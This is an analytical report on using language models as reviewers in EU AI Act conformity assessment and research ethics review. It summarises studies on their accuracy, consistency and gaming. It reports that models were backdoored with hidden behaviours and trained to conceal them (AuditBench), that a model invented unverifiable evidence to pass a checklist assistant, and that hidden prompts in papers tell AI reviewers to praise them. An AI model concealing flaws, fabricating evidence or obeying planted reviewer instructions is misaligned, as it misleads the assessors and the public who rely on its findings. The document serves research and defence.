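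A study from another field suggests that newer models still differ a good deal from experts and from one another. *MA-Bench* (2026) had models judge whether written operational plans met set criteria, and compared their verdicts on 190 items with those of an expert panel. Kappa was 0.54 for GPT-5.6, 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5. These figures are well below 0.863, but they concern a different task. Kappa between two experts averaged only 0.43, so GPT-5.6 agreed with the panel more than one expert typically agreed with another.

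The instructions mattered here too, because softer marking rules lowered GPT-5.6's kappa to 0.46. Gemini and Claude also gave consistently higher marks than GPT-5.6 but ranked the planners in nearly the same order. An assessment body that replaced one AI reviewer with another and kept the same pass mark could start approving more systems even though nobody had decided to lower the standard.

Knowledge of the AI Act is easier to test than judgement. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems on 110 questions about the Act. Five were specialist assistants that companies and a university laboratory had entered in a competition, and three were general-purpose systems that could search the web or look up relevant passages. Experts listed the points each answer had to contain, and another model, GPT-5.4, checked whether the answers included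 them. A person rechecked 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and agreed with all of them.

GPT-5.5 with a program for looking up passages answered 89.4 per cent of the questions fully correctly. Only two of the five specialist assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems on the overall score, which also rewarded speed, brevity and precise references. These two had no real advantage on correctness alone, with 89.1 and 90.3 per cent. The weakest specialist scored 62.7 per cent, so a company that buys a product because it is made for compliance work may get something worse than a general model.

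Some errors would matter in an assessment. One question described a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts another company's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. The contractor is both the system's provider and its user, and has duties in both roles. In 39 of 48 judgements, the answer lacked at least one required point, and the example answer given by Virgolin and colleagues left out the user's duties. An AI reviewer that made this mistake would not check whether the contractor fulfilled them. Other errors are debatable. The most frequent was answering "not necessarily" where the experts wanted a plain no, and Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the question-writer's preference.

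A model can state the law correctly and still misjudge a file, for instance by overlooking the gap in the CV tool's table of past applicants.

### Real files, and verdicts that change

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested current models on real documents that the FDA has published about blood glucose meters. The criteria, such as how many meters a study must include, came from FDA guidance. For each criterion, the model had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 of these requests to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days.

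Twelve of these 14 combinations of model and service gave differing verdicts on at least one request when the same request was repeated. In a single day, Claude Opus 5.5 gave differing verdicts on 11 of the 70 requests and GPT-6 Astra on 6, each through its developer's own service. One criterion required at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level with each meter. Opus 5.5 judged it satisfied once, not satisfied once and impossible to determine three times. It cited different studies in the same document for the two opposite verdicts.

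Suzuki measured only repeatability, but this limits how accurate the models can be. If each request has one correct verdict, two runs that disagree can't both be right, so the error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. Two runs of Opus 5.5 on the same request disagreed about 8 per cent of the time, so at least about 4 per cent of its verdicts were wrong. For GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's cloud service, the least consistent of the 14, the minimum is about 7 per cent. The true error rates could be much higher, because these minimums exclude mistakes that a model repeats in every run.

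Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4, on dedicated hardware with special settings, and it gave identical answers every time. That consistency makes an assessment easier to audit, but nobody has checked how many of the answers were correct. Suzuki works for a company in this field, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the work yet.

The evidence the models quoted varied between runs even more than their verdicts did. Opus 5.5 cited different passages on 23 of the 70 requests, about twice the number on which its verdict changed. An assessor who checks an AI reviewer's finding by reading the cited passage may therefore see different evidence depending on the run.

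### Compliance checkers on the market

Companies can already use online tools offered as compliance checkers for the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 of them, including one from the European Commission. Only two use AI. Eight are questionnaires that follow fixed rules, and the remaining two analyse test results or documentation without AI.

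The researchers invented six scenarios, among them a CV-screening tool, a spam filter and a system that recognises employees' emotions. They entered each into the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The reports show how little checking the tools do, but they are no evidence about the accuracy of language models, since none of the tools uses AI.

Ten of the 12 tools cover the rules on which practices the Act prohibits and which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five cover each article on what a high-risk system must achieve, including all five articles in AIReg-Bench. The provider of the CV tool would typically learn that its product is high-risk and that it has certain obligations, but it wouldn't learn whether its bias test was good enough. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of that caution is justified,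 but the reports often didn't identify the missing fact that would settle the matter.

The 12 tools also accepted users' answers without checking whether they were complete or consistent. One questionnaire classed a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification", although the prohibition concerns use by law enforcement in public places. A questionnaire can make this kind of error whether or not it uses AI.

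One of the two AI tools, a customised version of ChatGPT, wrongly classed the system in one scenario as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classed the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. A provider that used the tool before and after such a change of model would have received contradictory advice under the same product name. In another conversation, a checker classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The objection was justified, but a checker that gives way so easily might also abandon a correct answer.

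Newer systems seem steadier under this kind of pressure. In a second round of their test, Virgolin and colleagues put a long conversation before each question and then told the system that its answer might contain invented material. GPT-5.5 with the look-up program still got 89.1 per cent fully right, and the weakest of the general-purpose systems improved from 70.9 to 76.7 per cent.

Tao and colleagues report these as individual cases and give no error rate, because they didn't establish the correct legal answer for every output. They conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation.

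### Testing the system itself

An assessment body with access to the system can test it for flaws that the documentation doesn't mention. Some software runs a fixed list of checks, such as the 43 in *Governance-as-Code* (2026). An automated auditing agent is a language model that instead chooses each test based on earlier results. It sends the system a message, uses the reply to guess what might be wrong, and sends another message to test that guess. After many rounds, it reports its findings.

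In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent could find hidden behaviours in other models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another invented citations when users asked for sources on AI safety. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that there was a behaviour to find but not what it was. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

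The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, a second model wrote many different openings of a text, the suspect model continued them, and the agent received the results. Tools that examine the suspect model's internal calculations helped less.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The agent did worst on models that had learned from conversations and then undergone the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess. With these models, it succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of investigations, averaged over the tools, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

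One planted behaviour resembles discrimination by the CV tool. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work there would see nothing odd, and the agent rarely found the behaviour in plain conversation. Another tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own. The model kept inventing users from Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated different people. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

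The agent also failed even when it had good evidence. One model became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on, and the agent had summaries that described exactly this, but it reported that the model was flattering the user. In other cases, the agent followed false leads from a tool instead of continuing with questions that would have worked.

All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the study can't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound system. The agent also wasn't penalized for wrong guesses, whereas an assessment body would have to investigate all ten guesses. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a model.

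In other respects the results are probably too pessimistic for conformity assessment. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might do better. More importantly, an assessor usually knows what to look for. Submitting matched pairs of applications to the CV tool is much easier than searching for an unknown flaw. People sometimes fail at the open-ended task too. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which one of four human teams failed to find a hidden objective. In another exercise, access to a model's outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

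### What error rates mean for 1,000 submissions

Suppose an assessment body receives 1,000 submissions, of which 200 fail the requirements. Its AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of the failing ones and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI Act submissions.

The reviewer correctly flags 180 of the 200 failing systems and wrongly flags 120 of the 800 compliant ones. This means 180 of its 300 flags are correct, and 20 of the 700 systems it passes should have failed. It is right in 86 per cent of cases, and its unweighted kappa is 0.63.

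If the assessors read only the flagged files, they skip 700 files, but two in every five they do read are false alarms. They also miss all 20 false approvals. If they check passed files at random, they will find about one false approval in every 35 files.

The outcome also depends on how many submissions are bad. The next table varies that number for the same reviewer.

| Failing systems among 1,000 | Files flagged | Share of flags that are right | False approvals | Share of passed systems that should have failed | Kappa |
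|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 165 | 11% | 2 | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 200 | 300 | 60% | 20 | 2.9% | 0.63 |
| 500 | 525 | 86% | 50 | 10.5% | 0.75 |

When nearly every submission is sound, about nine flags in ten are false alarms, and assessors may stop taking them seriously. When half the submissions are bad, the flags are reliable, but one in ten approved systems should have failed. Kappa rises from 0.16 in the first case to 0.75 in the second, although the reviewer hasn't improved. An assessment body therefore can't use a score from a test in which most extracts lean towards a violation, as in AIReg-Bench, to predict agreement on its own files.

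The body can also make the reviewer stricter, for instance by raising the score that a system needs to pass. Suppose that, with 200 failing systems, a stricter setting halves the share of failing systems the reviewer misses to 5 per cent but doubles the share of compliant systems it wrongly flags to 30 per cent. False approvals fall from 20 to 10, while false alarms rise from 120 to 240, which is twelve more false alarms for each additional failing system caught. For insulin pumps that is probably worthwhile, since a false approval puts a dangerous device into use and a false alarm takes up an assessor's time. The provider of a CV tool has much less reason to choose the stricter setting, because it has to pay for that time itself and would bear little of the harm from a false approval.

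To make this choice, an assessment body needs at least a rough idea of how many of its submissions are bad. The refusal rate is a poor guide. Notified bodies have refused about 3 per cent of medical-device applications, but some of those refusals were for devices outside their remit, and manufacturers can fix a weak file during the assessment.

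## Can an AI judge ethical criteria, or only measurable ones?

An error rate makes sense only if each submission has a right answer. A file either contains a test report or it doesn't, so an AI reviewer that overlooks the report is wrong. But the AI Act also requires "appropriate" accuracy and oversight that works "effectively", and two careful assessors can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its accuracy is appropriate or its oversight effective. Some of the disagreement among the experts in AIReg-Bench was probably of this kind.

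### Three requirements for the CV tool

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. An AI reviewer could check this by submitting a test application to the CV tool and looking for it in the log. This is a factual criterion, because the evidence settles it once someone has specified what to look for. That specification has to be detailed, since a log that records when the tool scored an applicant, but not which version of the tool did so, would be little use to anyone investigating a complaint. *Governance-as-Code*, the set of 43 automated checks by Paul and Nandy, therefore has seven checks for logging. They cover factual questions, for example how long the company keeps the log, whether anyone could alter it unnoticed and whether each entry can be traced to a particular request.

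A requirement that error rates be similar for men and women is a threshold criterion. Someone has to choose a measure and a limit before the evidence can show whether a system meets it. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified women and 9 per cent of qualified men. The gap is three percentage points, or a third in relative terms. The tool would pass if the limit were five percentage points but fail if it were 20 per cent in relative terms.

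The choice of measure can matter even more than the limit. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. The tool shortlists 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are the same for men and women. Yet it shortlists 500 men and only 340 women. The tool passes if fairness means equal error rates, but fails if fairness means equal chances of being shortlisted. An AI reviewer can quickly do both calculations, but it can't determine from the results which measure to use.

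Effective human oversight is a judgement criterion, so someone has to weigh considerations that have no common unit. Suppose a recruiter sees 300 scores a day from a hiring tool, can overrule any of them, and overrules 2 per cent. The tool may nearly always be right, or the recruiter may have stopped checking the scores. Interviews and records of the time spent on each application would help show which. Someone would still have to judge whether the arrangement is good enough, given what rejected applicants stand to lose and what it would cost to give recruiters more time.

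The Act's requirement that the remaining risks be acceptable is similar. If the tool undervalues people returning from a long illness, and correcting this would make it less accurate for everyone else, the assessor has to weigh one group's loss against another's.

A language model will write its findings on the log, the error rates and the oversight in much the same style, so a reader can't tell from the tone which findings rest on facts and which on unstated choices.

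### Turning a broad requirement into a test

The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translated the AI Act into tests for large language models. It derives technical requirements from the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI, then assigns benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) to those requirements. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the framework.

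One benchmark for technical robustness is the BoolQ Contrast Set. It slightly changes yes-or-no questions about a passage so that the right answer changes too, and a model loses points if it keeps giving the old answer. This reduces a legal requirement for robustness to a percentage on a reading test. The percentage may be informative about a language model in general, but it is little evidence of whether a CV tool can handle a CV with an unusual layout.

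The researchers ran the benchmarks on 12 models and found serious shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks. They set no pass mark, and wrote that until concrete compliance standards exist, they can't use the scores to conclude whether a model complies. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* nevertheless reports that none of the 12 models fully complies with the Act, a conclusion that requires a pass mark. It also lists no technical requirement under the principle of human agency, so a model could do well on every benchmark without anyone having examined whether people can control it.

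Paul and Nandy do set pass marks. They accept that the Act supplies no numbers, so they make the company declare each number and record where it came from, which lets an assessor dispute it. For robustness the rule is:

pass mark = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The provider states the claimed level in its technical documentation and also declares how large a drop it will tolerate. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95 per cent of attacks, the tolerated drop is three points and the floor is 85 per cent. The chatbot must resist 92 per cent to pass. If the provider had claimed only 87 per cent, the pass mark would be the floor of 85 per cent. A provider that claims less therefore has an easier test, down to the floor, so the public's protection depends mostly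 on who sets the floor.

For fairness, the framework deals with systems that write text. Suppose the CV tool also writes a short assessment of each candidate. The software submits the same application many times and changes only one detail, such as the candidate's age band or implied gender. It then measures eight features of the resulting texts:

- how positive the advice is
- the balance between words of caution and words of opportunity
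- how much the text hedges
- how forcefully it recommends something
- its reading level
- how many claims it makes for its length
- how often it adds a disclaimer or refuses
- how often it gives figures

The tool fails if any of the eight features differs between groups by more than chance would explain. When Paul and Nandy tested an advisory chatbot this way with 500 queries, three features differed.

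They call the eight features a floor, because the test misses any other kind of bias. The CV tool might praise men for leadership and women for helpfulness in equally warm and confident sentences, and none of the eight features would capture the difference. The test for chance also depends on how many cases the company chooses to run. With 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, chance could easily produce the gap between 12 and 9 per cent. With 1,000 of each, the same gap would count as a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level. A company that runs few tests is therefore more likely to pass, whether or not it intends to be lenient with itself.

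The framework also quantifies oversight. The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and staff checked 50 of them. The software calculated how many they would have to check to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence, and it flagged 50 as far too few. But "detect" could mean at least two things. If 5 per cent of the answers are bad, staff need to read 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer, so 50 is nearly enough. To estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, they need to read about 370. Either way, the framework replaces a judgement about oversight with a threshold that is easier to assess but doesn't show whether staff understand the answers they read or could stop the chatbot in time.

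Paul and Nandy report that the checks reproduced all 12 findings of a manual audit across the two systems they tested. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged. But the checks and the reported failures both rest on one reading of the Act, so the match can't show that the pass marks are right.

The choices for the CV tool look like this when the provider assesses itself:

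| Step | Choice to make | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| From the Act's words to a property | Whether "possible biases" means unequal error rates or unequal shortlisting | The provider, until a harmonised standard settles it |
| From the property to a test | Which groups to compare, and whose past decisions define "qualified" | The provider, or whoever designed the test it uses |
| From a score to a pass | How large a gap to tolerate | The provider, above any floor in a standard |
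| From several results to a verdict | Whether high accuracy can make up for a gap between groups | The provider |

The people the tool rejects have no say in these choices. The choices remain even if the provider just gives an AI reviewer the text of the Act and asks for a verdict, because the verdict then depends on whatever unwritten limit the model's training and instructions imply.

### AI on research ethics committees

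Research ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, decide whether studies on people may go ahead. They check whether a study follows rules, such as what a consent form must contain, and weigh its risks against its value. Experiments with AI on these committees offer some of the closest evidence on criteria that require judgement, although the committees review research proposals rather than AI products.

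Language models do fairly well at the factual part of research ethics review. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract information from Japanese research documents. It reached 80 per cent agreement on a study's aims and background and 100 per cent on its design. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* asked three chatbots 32 standard questions about the information sheets in six clinical trial applications, to check the sheets against the UK Health Research Authority's standards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate. The models in both studies had to find and compare statements, but were not asked to judge whether the risk to patients was worth taking.

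Finding broken rules is harder. *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 real, anonymised research applications, and experts marked which rules each one broke. In the first round, the models received only the application. In the second, software selected the applicable rules, found the five passages in the application most relevant to each rule, and prompted the model for a verdict on that rule.

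| Model | Violations found, application only | Reported violations that were real | Violations found, with rules supplied | Reported violations that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 33% | 46% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 22% | 63% | 68% |
| Mirror's own model | not tested | not tested | 94% | 76% |

These are older models, and current ones would probably find more on their own, but the improvement from supplying the rules is still striking. Mirror's own model is small, but it beat much larger ones after its developers trained it on about 41,000 questions and answers about research ethics. However, people had already done part of the interpretation. The software breaks each regulation down into who must do what and under which conditions, and experts correct the conditions because the software makes most of its mistakes there. The test was also designed for low-risk research,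 and the applications were mostly for standard life-science studies.

Ding and colleagues used a panel of AI agents to review proposals that need a committee's judgement. The agents play a lawyer, a doctor, an ethicist and other members, and they question another agent playing the researcher. Senior ethicists wrote ten proposals with problems that no explicit rule covers. There was no answer key, so the comparison consists of expert comments, and the results are two case studies.

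For a proposed genetic study of families, two general models raised consent and privacy, but only Mirror's panel raised the question of what would happen if a test revealed that a child's father wasn't the biological father. For the other proposal, a trial of a herbal formula, the general models identified no major ethical concern, while the panel requested evidence on the toxicity of each ingredient. Both are good points, and a real committee might well have raised them. But Mirror's developers chose these cases, and two cases can't show how often the system raises good points or wastes researchers' time with bad ones.

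A smaller study, *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025), compared AI reports directly with those of human ethicists. Two ethicists independently reviewed a proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos in which young girls promote beauty products. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times with nearly the same instructions.

All ten AI reports covered the three concerns that the ethicists shared: privacy, biased data and the vulnerability of children. All ten also discussed whether the researchers could justify not asking for consent, which only one ethicist had raised. Only the AI reports mentioned data security. One ethicist asked whether collecting public videos counts as research on human subjects, which affects what oversight rules apply, but none of the AI reports addressed this question. None mentioned the environmental impact of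 the AI tools in the study.

The AI reports thus covered the standard topics well but missed a question about whether the standard framework applied. An AI reviewer of the CV tool could plausibly have the same weakness. It might examine the bias test thoroughly and never ask whether a company should be ranking people by the trait in question. One proposal doesn't establish a pattern, though, and Hey and colleagues note that further runs might have produced the missing questions.

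*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates in AI-Based Systems* describes an AI agent that drafts ethical requirements from descriptions of planned systems. In two case studies, its drafts included most of the requirements that researchers had identified. Drafting requirements is useful at the design stage, but an assessor still has to decide whether the finished system meets them.

None of these studies measured agreement with a committee's final decisions. Academic peer review also relies on expert judgement, and its decisions can be public. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave three models released this year 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Both the models' and the human reviewers' ratings distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones, but only the human ratings distinguished papers chosen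 for talks from those chosen for posters. Criticism of missing comparisons with other methods was more common in the models' reviews, while criticism of computing costs was more common in the human reviews.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. At the conference's real acceptance rate, the best of the AI methods reached a kappa of only 0.112, and rejecting every paper would have been about as accurate as any of them. Both results can be true, because accepted papers can get higher ratings on average even if the rating is a poor guide to any individual paper. But an assessment body has to decide about individual products.

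Institutions are already using such systems. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that a new version is in use at the university and at a national pilot base for medical AI led by one of its hospitals. Mirror now covers medical AI, so it is helping to judge the ethics of other AI systems. The university says it assists ethics committees and doesn't replace them. The announcement includes no error rates.

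Some other products offer much less. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary survey of 42 AI applications made for ethics boards or their applicants. Only four had been trained specifically for this work, one of them on a single consent form. Only five could describe what a board does, which studies it reviews and what consent normally requires.

### Is it enough to match the committee's verdict?

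Some people object to AI review of ethical criteria even if its verdicts are good, because they see ethical review as deliberation among people who listen to one another, can change their minds and have to answer for the result. On this view, a program that perfectly predicted a committee's votes would still lack everything that gives those votes authority. Hey and colleagues, who favour AI as an aid to researchers, consider it a category mistake to ascribe ethical values to a language model. They think people who make this mistake will gradually come to hand ethical analysis over to AI, which they regard as morally dangerous.

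An experiment by Zohny (2025) supports part of this. In *Simulating Ethics*, he had language models play committee members, each with a fixed moral outlook, and debate a medical dilemma. He then changed some of the members and kept the facts the same. The panels reached the same conclusion by different arguments. When the panel included members who stressed duties and rights, the debate turned towards legal risk, public trust and the moral injury that a decision can cause, and four members who sat on both panels changed their final positions. A comparison of the conclusions alone would miss these differences, but the reasons matter because they will guide the next case, which may turn out differently.

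Zohny draws a more hopeful lesson from it. On the blog of the Uehiro Oxford Institute, he points out that we rarely see which arguments a human committee rejected, or how other members might have decided. AI panels can set out those arguments for people to consider. That is a reason to use AI within deliberation, even if people don't accept the panel's vote.

The objection also assumes that human committees deliberate. Hey and colleagues say that the feedback researchers get from ethics boards tends to focus on regulatory compliance, and that researchers often find it bureaucratic. Where a board mostly checks forms, having an AI check them instead removes little deliberation. The CV tool may have no committee at all, since the Act lets the provider assess itself. An AI reviewer that asks the provider's staff why the tool shortlists so few people over 55 may start a discussion they would otherwise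 never have had.

The objection about accountability for the result is harder to answer. If the provider tolerates a three-point gap between men and women, a rejected applicant can reasonably want a person to defend that decision. A model can generate a defence of it as easily as a defence of the opposite decision.

### Is a stated standard fairer?

Others think the present system is unfair to applicants because the outcome depends on who reviews the file. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) count inconsistency and delays among the main problems of ethics boards. They propose language models trained on the boards' own material, partly to check decisions for consistency. In an interview about the paper, one of them suggests that when a board is about to depart from its own precedents, such a model could prompt it to reconsider or give further reasons. The board would still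 make the decision but would have to explain why two similar cases came out differently.

Human reviewers differ from one another too. *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents an AI assistant for ethics review in the social sciences and humanities, makes this point in reply to complaints that AI reviewers are unreliable. In the beauty-video study, one ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, with only three in common. But the ethicists weren't asked for a verdict, so the study doesn't show whether they would have reached different ones.

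The models in that study were also consistent in a less helpful way. GPT-4o raised possible bias in the selection of subjects in all five of its reports, and Claude in none, so the choice of model mattered here too. Each model raised 7.6 issues on average, most often eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual length of the models' answers more than the proposal itself. An AI reviewer that consistently finds about eight concerns in every file would not be much use for telling a good file from a bad one.

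Much of the fairness in a stated standard comes from stating it, which doesn't require AI. If a regulator published a limit of five percentage points for the gap in error rates, human assessors could apply it as evenly as an AI, and applicants could argue about it in public before it took effect. The case for consistency is therefore strong for factual and threshold criteria, but weaker for judgement criteria, where a model gives the appearance of a standard that nobody has stated. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports a related fear that commercial ethics boards would use AI to put efficiency first.

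The wording of the instructions can also change the outcome. GPT-4o scored documentation lower when told to be "harsh" instead of "rigorous". Fukataki and colleagues got more accurate and more consistent answers with instructions written specifically for their task. In Zohny's panels, the instructions determined which moral outlooks were represented. Writing instructions involves the same kind of value choice as setting a threshold, but outsiders can find and dispute a threshold more easily.

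The effects of language and culture are harder to separate from those of wording. Fukataki and colleagues wrote their special instructions in Japanese, but they didn't compare the same documents in two languages, so the improvement may come from better instructions rather than from the use of Japanese. Hey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of cultural bias in language models' moral judgements.

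The criteria also vary between countries, even when the wording is the same. China issued trial rules for the ethics review of AI in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviews should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether a system is controllable and trustworthy. Most of these criteria could also appear in a European document. But CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the review committees' task as confirming that a technology endangers neither human lives nor the social order led by the Communist Party. An AI reviewer trained to apply "fairness" or "controllability" in one of these settings may misapply it in the other, and the mistake might not be visible in its report.

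In the EU, which has 24 official languages, an assessment body could cheaply test part of this by giving its AI reviewer the CV tool's documentation in German and in Polish and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differed, the reviewer would be holding applicants to different standards depending on the language of their files. If they agreed, the body would still have to decide whether the standard was right.

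## How can applicants game an AI reviewer, and what limits it?

Most of the error rates discussed so far come from files that nobody wrote to deceive the reviewer. A company that needs a certificate has good reason to look for the reviewer's weaknesses, and some companies will exploit them. Applicants already try most of these tricks on human assessors, but an AI reviewer makes several of them much easier.

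### Four kinds of gaming

Suppose the provider of the CV tool knows it scores women too low. The provider could polish the file by rewriting the account of its bias test to sound thorough, without changing the tool. It could invent evidence, such as a second bias test that never took place. It could plant text in the file asking the AI reviewer for a good verdict. Or it could build the tool to score women fairly only while an assessor is checking.

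| Kind of gaming | Does it work on human reviewers? | What an AI reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing the file | Yes, up to a point | The applicant can try many versions and keep the one that scores best |
| Inventing evidence | Yes, if they don't check the source | Another AI can supply plausible details in seconds |
| Planting text for the reviewer | Only if they give the file to an AI | The trick exists only because of AI |
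| Building a system that behaves better under test | Yes | Tests that a program generates may be easier to recognise |

Most of the evidence on polishing comes from academic peer review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, notes that many revisions that please a reviewer are legitimate. If a provider moves its bias test from an appendix to the main text, for example, the reviewer finds it sooner. Polishing becomes gaming when it changes the verdict without improving the product or making it easier to assess.

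Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers repeatedly changed the presentation of papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments, but kept the scientific evidence the same. The attack succeeded in 75.1 per cent of cases, and scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Some criticisms became milder or disappeared, although the weaknesses remained.

Another experiment may explain why this works. Researchers made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 of them, the change destroyed the support for a scientific claim, and in the other 540 it left the science intact. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that the scores depend little on whether a paper's argument holds up and mostly on its presentation.

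If a notified body builds its AI reviewer on a commercial model, a pump manufacturer can rent the same model, run drafts through it as often as it likes and predict the verdict before submitting anything. A human assessor is harder to practise on, because the manufacturer can't show the same person forty drafts in one night, and the assessor would remember the earlier ones. Keeping the model's name secret would give the notified body only limited protection. Wang and colleagues report that AI reviewers share enough preferences for an applicant to practise on one and use the result on another.

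### Goodhart's law and the Volkswagen case

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships in the economy tend to break down once a government uses them to steer it. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more simply as the idea that a measure used as a target stops measuring well. Suppose that, before anyone used AI reviewers, the companies that tested carefully for bias also wrote the longest reports about it. An AI reviewer trained on those reports might learn to favour long ones. Once applicants notice this, careless companies will write long reports too, and length will no longer indicate careful testing.

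The best-known case of gaming a product test is Volkswagen's emissions software. Authorities measured nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars in a laboratory, where the cars ran on rollers through a fixed driving programme. Volkswagen installed software that recognised these conditions and ran the exhaust cleaning at full strength only during the test. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

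The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the test relied on cars behaving on the road as they do on rollers. That was a reasonable assumption until a manufacturer designed its cars to pass the roller test. Reading Volkswagen's documents more carefully would probably not have exposed the software either. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in September 2015. The EU has since added road tests to its approval of new cars.

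### The NeurIPS checklist experiment

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper reports error bars and describes the computers used. Authors justify each answer, much as a provider does in its technical documentation. In 2024, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors an assistant based on GPT-4, described in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, that compared each answer with the paper and marked it as fine or needing improvement. Authors made 234 voluntary submissions, and the conference's reviewers never saw the results.

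Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70 per cent found it useful and a similar share planned to make changes. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. The assistant did ask for improvements to between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in every submission.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested what would happen if a conference used the assistant as a gatekeeper. They had another model, GPT-4o, use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the authors' justifications in up to three rounds, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some rewrites, GPT-4o invented details, such as a description of computer hardware that appeared in neither the paper nor the original justification, and a link to a code repository. The assistant passed both. It couldn't have opened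 the link, because it processed only the text of the submission.

The assistant was thus too strict for many honest authors and still easy to deceive. It required more detail but couldn't check whether that detail was true. A current model might detect contradictions between a justification and the paper more often than the older GPT-4, but it still couldn't detect from the file alone that a justification consistent with the paper was made up.

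Honest authors also changed their behaviour. In 40 resubmissions of the same paper, more than half of the justifications they changed at least doubled in length. When a justification changed, its verdict improved 13 per cent of the time and got worse 5 per cent of the time. Some of the extra text surely helped readers, but if a reviewer rewards length, Goodhart's law would also begin to take effect this way.

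### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were putting instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in text that human readers wouldn't notice. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on a public preprint server. Most of the instructions were only to praise or accept the paper, but three papers listed which strengths the reviewer should praise and which trivial weaknesses it should mention. The true number of papers with hidden instructions is probably higher, because authors can include the text when they submit to a conference and delete it before they publish.

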